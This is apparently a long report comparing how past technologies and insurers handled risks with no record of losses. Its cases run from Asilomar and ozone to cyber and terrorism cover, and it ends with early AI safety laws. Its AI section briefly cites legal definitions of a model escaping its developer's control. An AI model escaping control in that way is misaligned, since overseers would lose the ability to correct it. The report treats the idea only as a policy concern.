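This is why the guidelines combined weakened bacteria with physical barriers. The bacteria were also hardier than their designers thought. The geneticist George Church and colleagues later found that disabled strains could live on nutrients released when ordinary *E. coli*, which is common in sewers, broke open.

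The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, not a law. Other federal agencies agreed to apply them too (Congressional Research Service 1982), but could enforce them only against researchers who took federal funds. Private companies were free to ignore them. Even so, Berg thought that companies followed them more carefully than most universities did, because neighbours would have picketed any plant caught breaking them. Bills for stricter controls failed in Congress, but the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months in 1976 while a review board of mostly non-scientists studied it.

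### How real and how new the danger was

Scientists had feared accidents from recombinant DNA research, but *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports no documented harm to public health from hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years. The NIH gradually loosened its rules until most of the work needed no special permission.

In *The Asilomar Conference*, the fullest study of Asilomar as a model for AI safety, Grace (2015) asked whether the scientists should have known that they were overestimating the danger. The biologist Bernard Davis had argued in 1974 that bacteria with borrowed genes would have no advantage in nature and would die out, so only laboratory workers were at risk. Scientists later learned that microbes take up foreign DNA all the time. But there were also arguments for caution, such as the microbiologist Roy Curtiss's worry that gut bacteria with a gene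 for digesting cellulose would break down the fibre in people's diets and so cause more bowel disease, perhaps including cancer.

Berg told Grace that members of the 1974 committee privately thought there was little or no risk, but nobody could say it was zero. Precautions can be worth taking even when the risk is probably small, so the lack of accidents does not prove the committee was wrong. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, soon decided it was a mistake. Grace found no decisive evidence either way.

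The danger was also less novel than it looked. The organisms were new, but people already knew about mutant microbes and species that run wild on a new continent. Safety cabinets and air locks existed for natural germs, but many of the biochemists rushing into the field had never used them, and some poured live cultures down the sink. In January 1973 Berg held a meeting at Asilomar on the hazards of natural tumour viruses, and that March smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and two people died. Neither the 1974 letter nor the Asilomar statement relied on any accident, though someone who thinks that losses come first could call this history the real cause of both. They were concerned with the risks of experiments that scientists planned to do within months.

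The meeting's short horizon limits what we can learn from it. Grace found no sign that participants tried to prevent anything more than fifteen years away, and Baltimore recalled that what was already possible kept everyone busy enough.

Nobody knows how well the rules would have worked against a dangerous organism. Grace imagines organisms escaping once a month, and precautions that halve the rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, the precautions prevent half the illness. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they extend the average wait for it from one month to two. Such rules can be good enough for harms that people survive but almost useless against an organism that could destroy civilisation.

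The organisers could forbid the work, which boiler inspectors and insurers seldom did. But it is doubtful that they would have forbidden a large part of their own field. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another organiser, all noticed that scientists could see the danger in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if he had needed the technique himself.

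### Whether scientists kept outsiders away

Critics of Asilomar object mainly to who made the decisions. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) collects their complaints, including the historian of science Ben Hurlbut's argument that the public should help shape a technology rather than leave that to people who stand to profit from it. Most of the participants worked in fields that would benefit from the research. Few came from the health sciences, and none represented environmental groups. The organisers also kept the genetic engineering of people and the use of the technique in weapons off the agenda.

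Some participants also had complaints. Boyer thought the effort to avoid government regulation was self-serving. The organisers revised the statement after the vote, and the biologist Robert Sinsheimer thought the final version differed in several significant ways from the one he had voted on. Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method with Boyer, said people who disagreed were afraid to say so.

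Berg replied that the meeting had to deal with the experiments people were about to do, and that the other issues were still far off. More than a tenth of the attendees were journalists, who were free to report the quarrels. Berg also thought the public trusted scientists who had raised the problem themselves even though this hindered their own work. Baltimore told Grace that the participants knew about the ethical questions but felt unqualified to answer them for everyone else. That is a better reason to invite other people than to leave the questions out.

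The process opened up afterwards, when NIH spent sixteen months on its guidelines, held public meetings, and took advice from people in law, ethics, consumer affairs and environmental protection. But by then the discussion was limited to containing bacteria in a laboratory, and the excluded subjects turned out to matter more. The Soviet Union used recombinant DNA in its weapons programme, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of a recent follow-up meeting, notes that containment also has little to offer for organisms that people mean to release, such as modified crops.

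The critics are right that a small group with a stake in the outcome chose which question to ask. But there is little evidence that this made the laboratory rules worse, since the rules were, if anything, too strict. In 2000 many of the original organisers met again and agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinions had hardened and too many scientists had commercial interests. Berg thought a similar meeting on stem cells would end in deadlock.

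### Space rules before anyone was hurt

After Sputnik, the first satellite, went up in October 1957, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that space probes might carry microbes from Earth to other worlds. If the microbes grew there, scientists could not be sure whether life found on Mars was Martian. The US National Academy of Sciences took up the warning in early 1958, and an international scientific committee proposed precautions that year, before any probe had reached the Moon. The work passed to the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body that still maintains the rules on what is now called planetary protection.

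In 1964 COSPAR put numbers on them. The chance that a lander carried a single living organism had to be below 1 in 10,000, and the chance that an unsterilised spacecraft would hit a planet by accident had to be no more than 3 in 100,000. If a hundred landers only just met the first standard, the chance that at least one carried something alive would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent

NASA relaxed the rules against contamination when they interfered with its missions. It baked its early Ranger Moon probes to sterilise them, but after several failures it suspected that the heat was ruining the electronics and stopped. Few scientists expected anything to grow on the Moon anyway. NASA did bake the Viking landers it sent to Mars in 1975. Samples brought back to Earth could endanger people as well as science, so NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts for three weeks in 1969. But they had already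 opened their capsule in the Pacific, where any lunar microbe could have got out.

Governments wrote the principle into the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967. States must avoid harmfully contaminating other worlds or harming Earth with anything they bring back. They may not put nuclear weapons in orbit or build military bases on the Moon. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international cooperation, groups the treaty with the Antarctic Treaty as an agreement that governments reached before a major disaster.

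Governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any such weapon had hurt anyone, although a nuclear test in space had already done damage. In July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific. It put out street lights in Hawaii, and its radiation disabled several satellites over the following months. The next year governments banned nuclear tests in space, and the United Nations called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty turned that request into law. The 1962 test may well have helped bring about these rules.

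The ban also took little from either superpower that it wanted, because missiles on the ground were more accurate than bombs in orbit, easier to control and less costly. Even so, the Soviet Union tested, and later deployed, a missile whose warhead would enter orbit but come down before completing a full orbit. The American government decided that this did not break the treaty. Nobody inspects satellites for warheads, and the treaty has depended on its members having little reason to cheat.

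### The ozone layer before and after the hole

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of it. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a cycle:

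Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine from CFCs is not used up when it destroys ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had measured any ozone loss from CFCs, but the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades, so waiting for proof would have meant living with the damage for a long time.

This theory was enough to change the law. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and Sweden, Canada and Norway adopted similar bans over the next few years. In 1980 the European Community told its members to cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 percent from the 1976 level. The Option Space says that the chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation for ten years, until 1985. The lobbying succeeded for refrigerators, foams and solvents, but not for spray cans, which had been the largest single use of CFCs.

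The theory did not persuade governments to do much more. Deodorant makers could switch to other propellants or pump sprays at little cost, but manufacturers had no replacement as easy for the CFCs used in refrigerators and in cleaning electronics. World production of the two main CFCs fell after 1974, then began to rise again in the early 1980s. The forecasts also became less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual ozone loss of about 16 percent, but by 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4 percent.

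Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985. It committed them to research and to sharing information but did not limit CFCs. The United States and its allies had wanted other countries to copy their aerosol bans, while the European Community preferred the cap it already had on production capacity, which its factories were far from reaching. They agreed to keep negotiating and planned a binding protocol for 1987.

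Eight weeks later, on 16 May, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. NASA's satellites had recorded the drop, but its software had marked the readings as probable errors. The ozone hole was a warning shot only in the broad sense, since nobody could identify a person it had injured.

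In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze consumption of the main CFCs and then required rich countries to halve it by the end of the century. The ozone hole may not have produced the treaty, since governments had set the date for it before they knew about the hole. Scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the hole, and the negotiators officially left it out of their calculations. They must have had it in mind, though, and the American proposals of 1986 went well beyond a ban on spray cans.

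The ozone hole had its clearest effect after the treaty was signed. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments through the hole announced strong evidence that chlorine had caused it. In March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them. In 1990 governments replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out. The Option Space credits the protocol partly to substitutes that DuPont had already developed. But in 1986 DuPont had said only that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market, so the prospect of regulation also helped to produce them.

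The theory led some rich countries to give up CFC spray cans and produced a convention with a timetable but no limits. After scientists observed the ozone hole and traced it to chlorine, governments agreed to give up CFCs altogether. Without the hole, governments would probably still have agreed on a protocol, but a weaker one.

### Szilárd and the search for other early actions

The physicist Leó Szilárd acted on a danger much further off than any of these. His 1934 patent on the chain reaction came more than four years before anyone split a uranium atom on purpose. According to AI Impacts, the British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty later agreed to do so. Szilárd had told the Admiralty that the process could lead to bombs many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

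After the discovery of fission, Szilárd pressed other physicists to hold back their results. In the spring of 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined and published, and for a time the effort collapsed. By mid-1940, with war under way in Europe, American journals were withholding papers on fission. Szilárd and Albert Einstein had already taken a different course in the summer of 1939. [...]

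## Whether a risk can be priced without past losses: cyber and terrorism cover

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 only had to agree that the danger might be real. An insurer covering a new danger also has to set a price, which requires some idea of how often losses will happen. Insurers began covering computer attacks before any attack had been a disaster, and for years they insured American offices and factories against terrorism without charging for it. These two markets show how well insurers can price a risk without past losses.

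### What a clean record proves

Suppose nothing has gone wrong in n years. If the chance of a loss is p a year and the years are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95 percent standard, the highest p that the record leaves plausible is the one that would produce it only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A hundred years without a loss cannot rule out a 3 percent annual risk of one. In 1957, the most pessimistic odds that experts gave the Brookhaven group were one major release in 100,000 reactor-years. Confirming those odds would take 300,000 reactor-years without a major release.

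An insurer can collect experience faster by covering many customers, since a thousand policies provide a thousand policy-years every year. Suppose each policy pays $1 million, costs $15,000 a year and has a 1 percent annual chance of a claim. The insurer collects $15 million a year and expects ten claims, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, there will be more than 15 claims about one year in twenty, and more than 20 in fewer than two years out of a thousand, so a $5 million reserve, enough to pay five more claims, makes the business very safe.

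Now suppose the thousand customers all depend on the same software, which has a 1 percent chance each year of failing and ruining them all, at a cost to the insurer of $1 billion. For a long time this second business will look better than the first, because it has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. After those ten years, an insurer that counted 10,000 policy-years without a claim would put the annual risk below 0.03 percent, when it is really 1 percent. But the customers fail together, so the insurer has seen only ten independent trials, which cannot rule out an annual risk of 26 percent.

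Cyber insurers face some losses that affect one customer and others that affect many at once. A thief who steals one shop's card numbers does not harm the next shop, but a flaw in software that both shops use can harm them on the same day.

### Cyber policies before cyber disasters

*A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) dates the start of the cyber insurance market to 1997. By then, banks could already insure against computer fraud, and a self-copying program called the Morris worm had disabled thousands of machines in 1988. But no attack had yet cost many companies large sums at once.

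Insurers disagreed about what cyber insurance should cover. A manager at Chubb expected lawsuits over what clients published online. Ty Sagalow of AIG wanted to cover income lost in a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. The broker Marsh designed cover that included hacking, fraud and viruses. To set a price, Sagalow's team treated an attack as a kind of fire and asked technology managers how the two would compare in frequency and recovery time. Sagalow later called the result "a complete guess".

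The guessed price seems to have been much too high. Insurers judge their prices by the loss ratio, the cost of claims as a share of premiums. AIG's early cyber business reportedly had sales of $100 million and a loss ratio of 11 percent, when insurers usually aim for about 40 to 60. Overcharging is a fairly safe way to enter a market with no record of losses, and it left money for prevention. AIG gave a 25 percent discount to clients whose security an outside body had certified. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping clients avoid losses, still a smaller share than the Victorian boiler insurers spent.

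The cyber insurance market later grew largely because laws made existing losses visible and expensive. In 2002 California required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data, and by 2007 more than half of the states had similar laws. A company that might once have kept quiet now had to pay for letters and lawyers, and often for a class action. Large thefts, such as that of 45.6 million card numbers from the retailer TJX, showed how much this could cost.

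Insurers still had little evidence for setting prices. They told state regulators that they based prices on surveys, guesses, competitors' prices and other lines of insurance. One reported no claims in three years. If it had 100 policies, 300 policy-years without a claim could not have ruled out a 1 percent yearly risk of a claim on each policy, even if losses were independent. Woods and Wolff found that insurers took the lack of claims as a reason to sell more. In 2018 the median loss ratio for American cyber policies was 35 percent, compared with 62 percent for property and casualty insurance as a whole.

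These profits attracted competitors, and clients began to choose whichever insurer asked the fewest questions. Insurers replaced most of their audits with questionnaires. After the 2013 data breach at the retailer Target, they became more careful about how much they could lose on one customer. Target had bought $100 million of cover from several insurers, and others had turned it away. Before the breach, a company could sometimes buy $300 million to $350 million of cover, but by 2014 the most it could usually get was about $250 million.

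### Cover that nobody had priced

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and destroyed data on their computers. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Trout puts the insured losses at $3 billion and notes that American cyber insurance had a loss ratio of only 32.4 percent that year. He concludes that insurers had priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well.

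The figures don't support this. Chubb's cyber premiums of $321 million in 2018 were 16 percent of the American market, so the whole market was about $2 billion. Even if it had been that large in 2017, a loss ratio of 32.4 percent would put all claims at about $650 million. Most of NotPetya's $3 billion must have fallen on other kinds of policy or on insurers elsewhere. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance.

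Insurers call this "silent" cover, which the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) defines as cover under policies that neither mention cyber losses nor exclude them. Nobody had charged Merck for malware risk because nobody had thought of a property policy as cyber insurance.

Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that the war exclusion applied to a Russian military attack. The New Jersey courts ruled that the clause was meant for armed conflict, and the parties settled in January 2024. According to a Lawfare review of Wolff's history of the market, American courts had generally supported insurers who wanted to keep cyber losses out of ordinary policies, but insurers needed careful wording to exclude them.

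In 2020, Lloyd's began requiring its underwriters to state whether a policy covered cyber losses, which moved the risk into policies that charged for it. From 2023, it also required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks severe enough to cripple a country, which left clients uninsured against the kind of attack most likely to hit them all at once.

### Ransomware and the repricing

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Gangs began attacking companies of every size in the late 2010s, and this time the losses did fall on cyber policies. Woods and Wolff collected the loss ratios that insurers reported to American regulators, which include these:

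| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | 29% | 28% | 61% | 77% | 54% |
| AXA | 57% | 66% | 98% | 87% | 66% |
| AIG | 36% | 55% | 101% | 131% | 48% |
| Travelers | 23% | 32% | 86% | 73% | 35% |

Most insurers had not foreseen the ransomware surge. One said it had redesigned its underwriting for ransomware in response, but "from my understanding and not from real data".

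Insurers still raised prices quickly. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), from the association of American state insurance regulators, shows that domestic insurers' cyber premiums rose by 75 percent in 2021 while the number of policies fell by 7 percent. Dividing premiums by policies gives an average price that nearly tripled, from about $685 in 2020 to $1,860 in 2022. The average is only a rough guide because it mixes small add-ons to other policies with large contracts. Ransomware attacks were frequent enough for insurers to learn from them, as they had from ordinary fires.

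Cyber insurance prices have been falling again, although claims have not. In 2024 American cyber premiums fell for the first time, by 7 percent to $9.1 billion, while domestic insurers received almost 40 percent more claims. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports figures from the ratings agency AM Best showing that the loss ratio rose for a second year in 2025, to 53 percent, passing 50 percent for the first time since the ransomware surge. Prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row. Premiums seemed to grow in 2025 mainly because the insurer Beazley moved business into the United States from abroad.

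An AM Best analyst told Reinsurance News that the ransomware surge had raised prices immediately, but this time they were falling faster as losses grew. Liability claims are also increasing, and since they take years to settle, today's loss ratio may understate what insurers will eventually pay. Competition can evidently lead insurers to disregard what they learned from losses within a few years, much as it did among American fire insurers after the Chicago and Boston fires.

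### Whether insurers made their clients safer

Wolff concludes in *Cyberinsurance Policy*, the first full history of cyber insurance, that it has not improved cybersecurity. This is supported by the years of short questionnaires, when insurers put most of their effort into what happened after an attack. They gave clients a list of approved specialists and often brought in a lawyer first, because lawsuits over stolen data were their largest expense.

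Ransomware gave insurers more reason to prevent attacks. Some began to refuse companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Others scanned clients' networks from outside, without inconveniencing the clients. One firm that warned clients about weaknesses ransomware gangs were exploiting reported a 65 percent fall in ransomware claims between April and September 2020.

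That figure comes from an insurer, covers six months and has no comparison group. Market figures are also hard to interpret. Woods and Wolff note that loss ratios improved in 2022, but that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted the gangs. The average ransom paid by American clients of the broker Aon fell by 77 percent in 2024, which the NAIC report attributes to better security and better negotiation. Negotiation saves the insurer money but doesn't make a break-in less likely. Companies that accept an insurer's conditions may also be the ones that would have taken care anyway, as some of the boiler owners were.

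Security companies have tried to compete with insurers by guaranteeing their own products. Woods and Wolff list more than twenty such warranties since 2014. The vendor can monitor a client's system continuously and insist on strict precautions, both of which insurers found difficult. But a warranty usually covers only the failures that the product is supposed to prevent. At a conference, a salesperson proudly told one of the researchers that the company had never paid out on its warranty.

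### Who would pay for a cyber catastrophe

No attack or failure has yet hit most cyber policies at once. The closest, which the U.S. Treasury calls a near miss, was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of computers in July 2024. Estimates of the insured losses range from $400 million to $1.5 billion, or 3 to 10 percent of the roughly $15 billion in premiums that cyber insurers collected worldwide that year.

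For larger events, insurers use computer models that simulate thousands of possible years and can estimate the loss to expect once in 1,000 years. Cyber insurance is less than thirty years old, so these estimates depend heavily on the modellers' judgement. One of the estimates Trout collected, from 2023, is that American insured losses can be expected to exceed $30 billion, about three years of premiums, once in 250 years.

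A $30 billion loss spread over 250 years averages $120 million a year, but someone has to have the full $30 billion available in the year it is needed. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, they will charge $1.5 billion a year, more than twelve times the average loss. Catastrophe cover can therefore look badly overpriced even when the estimate of the risk is exactly right.

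Cyber insurers raise some of this money by selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a stated disaster happens. Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* counts more than $1.3 billion of them in 2025 and reports that a shortage of loss data is holding back growth. Most of the protection comes from reinsurers, who took between 50 and 65 percent of cyber premiums in 2022. Five of them hold about 62 percent of that business. If two or three withdrew after a very bad year, many insurers would have to stop selling, which is how terrorism insurance has collapsed twice.

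### Terrorism cover in London and New York

In April 1992 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) exploded a lorry bomb outside the Baltic Exchange in the City of London, killing three people and causing damage usually estimated at £800 million. Reinsurers announced that they would stop covering terrorism in Britain when their contracts were due for renewal, and insurers could not cover the risk without them. That December the government promised to back a terrorism insurance pool.

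The pool, called Pool Re, opened in 1993. It is a mutual owned by insurers, who sell terrorism cover to businesses and pass the risk and most of the premium to the pool. If the pool runs out of money, the Treasury lends it more, and the pool repays the loan from later premiums. In April 1993, a month before the legislation became law, another IRA bomb wrecked part of Bishopsgate, also in the City. The pool paid those claims, and it has never had to borrow from the Treasury.

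A van bomb under the World Trade Center killed six people in February 1993 and cost insurers several hundred million dollars, but American insurers went on covering terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. On September 11, 2001, hijackers destroyed the towers and attacked the Pentagon. Insurers lost $32.5 billion by Trout's figure, which, adjusted for inflation, is close to the U.S. Treasury's figure of $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Reinsurers paid about two-thirds of the loss.

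Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism. Chicago's O'Hare airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards it could get only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. An insurer would break even at the old price if O'Hare suffered a total loss once in 6,000 years, and at the new price if it suffered one every 22 years. The price per dollar of cover rose about 276-fold (Trout gives more than 275). The danger to the airport surely hadn't risen nearly that much. The old price took almost no account of terrorism, and the new one reflected fear and a shortage of capital.

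Lenders and builders complained that projects could not go ahead without cover, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) cite the episode as a warning about risks that ordinary policies cover without pricing them, because insurers withdraw the cover after a loss, just as people discover they need it.

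### How the American backstop works

The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, who may decline it. If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses pass $200 million, the government shares the cost. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums from the year before in the kinds of insurance concerned. Above that, the government pays 80 percent. For an insurer with premiums P and losses L, the federal payment is

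0.8 × (L − 0.2P)

An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $500 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $300 million, for a total of $260 million. The government would pay the other $240 million.

After most attacks the government would then get back more than it spent. When insurers' own payments are below a threshold, $58.7 billion for 2026, the Treasury must recover 140 percent of its spending through surcharges on commercial policies. In this example it would collect $336 million, some of it from businesses that had declined terrorism cover. The September 11 losses would be close to the threshold at today's prices, so taxpayers would bear a lasting cost only after an attack with losses at least that large. Nobody owes anything on insured losses above $100 billion in a year, a limit like the one in the Price-Anderson Act.

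Congress meant the programme to last three years but has renewed it four times, most recently to the end of 2027. Estimates of the share of businesses that buy the cover start at around 60 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Treasury has never certified an attack under the programme. It reports that cover is generally available and affordable, and that market participants credit the programme for this. Nearly all the participants who sent comments were insurers, brokers or large buyers of insurance, who have an interest in keeping the programme.

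Between 2003 and 2025, insurers other than captives, which insure their own parent companies, earned about $64 billion for terrorism cover, roughly enough to pay for one attack on the scale of September 11. It is impossible to tell from the record whether this price is fair, because 23 years without a comparable attack cannot rule out a risk of 12 percent a year, or about one attack every eight years.

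Insurers have at least learned to charge customers different prices for terrorism cover. In 2025 the terrorism charge in workers' compensation policies ranged from 0.3 percent of the premium in Vermont to 19 percent in the District of Columbia. But insurers may exclude nuclear, biological and chemical attacks if they also exclude such losses from other causes, and many do.

### An imagined attack on data centres

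The U.S. Treasury has asked insurers for data on their terrorism cover every year since 2016, and responding has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest. In one part of this "data call", Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and asks larger insurers what it would cost them.

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) includes a scenario in which terrorists seize a loaded cargo jet leaving Dulles airport, near Washington, and blow it up 70 metres above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The blast equals ten tons of TNT and does severe damage within 500 metres, an area with 11 data centres and an electrical substation. It kills 40 percent of the insured workers in that area.

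At the same moment, malware planted earlier disables a large cloud provider across the United States. Each insurer has to choose the provider whose failure would hurt it most. A quarter of the service returns after 18 hours, another quarter after 36, a third after 72 and the rest after a week. Adding up the lost service gives

18 + (0.75 × 18) + (0.5 × 36) + (0.25 × 96) = 73.5 hours

which is like losing the whole provider for three days. Insurers estimate the claims, then divide them among their customers, themselves, their reinsurers and the government.

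They put the total at about $14.5 billion. The explosion and the deaths accounted for $1.6 billion. Lost cloud service accounted for nearly $13 billion, more than twice the $5.7 billion that the same kinds of insurer earned in 2025 from cyber policies eligible for the programme. The government would pay about $4.8 billion and then recover it. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, totalled about $1.5 billion.

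The exercise makes an insurer find out which of its policies would produce losses together, which a clean loss history can hide for decades. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) compare the data call to a war game in which professionals calculate the costs. They want the government to run a similar exercise for AI and stress that it is cheap. The whole terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run.

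But the data call covers only the size of the loss, not its likelihood. The Ashburn attack adds $145 million a year to what insurers ought to charge if it happens once in 100 years, but $14.5 million if it happens once in 1,000. Insurers must still guess which frequency is closer to the truth. Under the scenario, they also leave out lawsuits, assume that their exclusions for critical infrastructure would not apply, and use the recovery times they are given. Those assumptions make the answers comparable, but a real outage might last longer.

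### Do insurers fail only on risks they never considered?

Trout argues from four histories that insurers price a danger competently once they recognise it, even if they are unsure how often it will happen. He says they fail "ruinously" only with dangers they never thought of. Trout's employer sells insurance for AI and would benefit if people believed this, although he says the company did not pay for the research.

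The rule is easy to apply after the event, because any risk that insurers mispriced can look like one they hadn't considered. A fairer test is whether policies, exclusions or earlier losses show that insurers knew about the risk beforehand.

| Danger | What insurers knew beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive malware | Cyber insurers knew of it. Property insurers had not priced it | Cyber loss ratios stayed low, while property insurers faced large claims |
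| Ransomware | Some policies already listed ransom payments | Heavy losses, then much higher prices |
| Deaths in a pandemic | Life insurers had models and capital for it | They coped fairly well |
| Business closures in a pandemic | American insurers had drafted a virus exclusion in 2006 | Heavy losses and lawsuits, especially where the wording was unclear |
| A very large terrorist attack | Bombs in London and New York | Free cover, then withdrawal |
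| A reactor accident | Studies, inspections and a limit on cover | Steady profits |

Ransomware is the hardest case for Trout's argument. He attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to a failure to foresee the pandemic, which sent staff home to work on badly protected computers. The pandemic probably made the losses worse, but loss ratios had already risen at most of the large insurers in 2019, and some cyber policies had covered ransom payments for years. Insurers knew about the danger but misjudged how fast it would grow.

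Trout also says that cyber premiums have returned to their pre-pandemic level. The U.S. Treasury finds them closer to their 2022 peak than to pre-2019 prices. The average domestic policy cost about $1,620 in 2024, up from $680 in 2019. Loss ratios fell after 2021, so Trout is more accurate on that point. But a low loss ratio in an ordinary year is weak evidence of whether insurers have priced a catastrophe. By Trout's own standard, a ratio below 40 percent suggests overcharging, and the 2017 ratio was 32.4 percent.

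Terrorism is also a poor example of an unimagined danger. Reinsurers had refused to cover it in Britain eight years before September 11, and some of the same companies were reinsuring American offices. Nobody had imagined the scale of the September 11 attacks, but American insurers seem to have known of the danger and considered it too small to price separately.

Trout's nuclear history is the most encouraging example. A 1981 study calculated that the insurance pools' premiums implied one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, while the government's best-known study estimated one every 20,000. The insurers' figure fitted later experience better. Trout calls the difference two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 50. Premiums must also cover expenses and capital, so the underwriters probably expected accidents less often than once in 400 reactor-years. They had also seen the Three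 Mile Island accident by 1981, so the premiums may already have reflected a past loss.

The nuclear insurance pools priced reactors without a loss history and made money for decades. Life insurers did well in the pandemic for a similar reason, because they had planned for the danger and set money aside. The property insurers that paid for NotPetya had also recognised that computers could be attacked, but their policies neither charged for that risk nor set a separate limit on it. A limit helps an insurer survive a bad estimate. The nuclear pools have always had one, so they have never had to price an accident like Fukushima.

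## What has formed for AI before any catastrophe

The nuclear insurance pools limited their potential losses and then insured reactors that had never had a serious accident. With AI, governments have acted before insurers. The European Union and three American states have passed laws meant to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, while many insurers have asked regulators for permission to stop covering AI.

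California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which an AI model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. No known event has met this definition.

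Warnings about AI are much older than the laws governing it. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might one day take control, but for decades few officials had reason to treat this as more than speculation. The first credible warning is better dated to May 2023, when several hundred AI experts, including the heads of leading companies, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

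### Four laws

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost anything, during negotiations in 2022 and 2023, while ChatGPT was making such models famous. The Act became law in 2024. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Regulators can also consider other measures, such as the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to models that the threshold misses.

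These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 replaced a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill would have prohibited developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. It applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must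 also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects certain employees who report dangers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow much the same model, but give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, which the other two states do not, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

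| Law | Proposed | Enacted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2021, without these duties | 2024 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025, after SB 1047 in 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Before the legislature by April 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

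The proposal and enactment dates for the California and New York laws come from AGORA, a database of AI laws, in its entries *California SB 53* (2025) and *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

### What the sponsors cited

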